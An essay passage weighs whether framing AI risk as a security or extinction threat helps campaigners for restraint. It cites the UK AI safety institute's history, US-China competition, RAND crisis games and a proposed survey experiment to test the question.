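Supporters of restraint have some good reasons to use security language. Extinction warnings reached officials. Lazar and his co-authors noted in 2023 that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had both mentioned the risk. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged leaders to deal with an "existential threat" from uncontrolled AI development. In September 2026, according to Tegmark's institute, heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models.

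Security language may also redirect government funding. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that was originally meant to build the country's own AI capabilities as well as promote safety. After warnings that spring that AI could cause human extinction, the taskforce concentrated on safety research and became the world's first government AI safety institute. *Taking control* recounts that the taskforce's first chairman, Ian Hogarth, had called for an end to the race towards "godlike AI". This is perhaps the best example of alarm about a threat to humanity turning a national programme towards restraint, though Hogarth's appointment could explain much of the change.

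Some limits may be politically impossible without a sense of emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think AI would probably have to be securitized before governments could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 also relied on a security power.

Critics answer that officials may accept the warning but choose a different remedy. The British institute is an example they can use too. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The change was fairly modest, since the institute kept studying dangerous AI, but its founders' language about humanity didn't determine its later priorities.

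Max gives a reason to expect national concerns to prevail. He argues that competition with China already makes American officials receptive to claims about threats from commercial AI, including the claims behind chip export controls. He also expects people to resist securitization when its abstract warnings don't match their working experience. Someone who uses AI to write emails may find it easier to imagine a threat from China than one from a chatbot. If he is right, people will often take a vague warning about AI as a warning about China.

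*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND crisis games about AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to develop it would have a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses that bypassed normal government procedures. If real officials behave similarly, critics of racing would do better to challenge that belief than to argue about whether AI is a security issue.

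A survey experiment could help settle the dispute. Researchers could show American voters and congressional staff the same proposal to limit AI training, justified by American security, human survival or ordinary product safety, and then ask whether they support the limit, a national AGI project and nationalization. If the survival justification increased support only for the limit, that would be a strong point in favour of security language. If it increased support for all three, Sacks's warning would look well founded.

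Government records would be a stricter test. They could show whether new money went to evaluation and verification or to faster development after officials began to use extinction language, and whether those officials accepted limits on their own country's companies or only on foreigners. The two sides should also agree in advance on how long to wait, because more than three years after the Statement, no government has capped the capability of AI systems or openly launched an AGI Manhattan Project.
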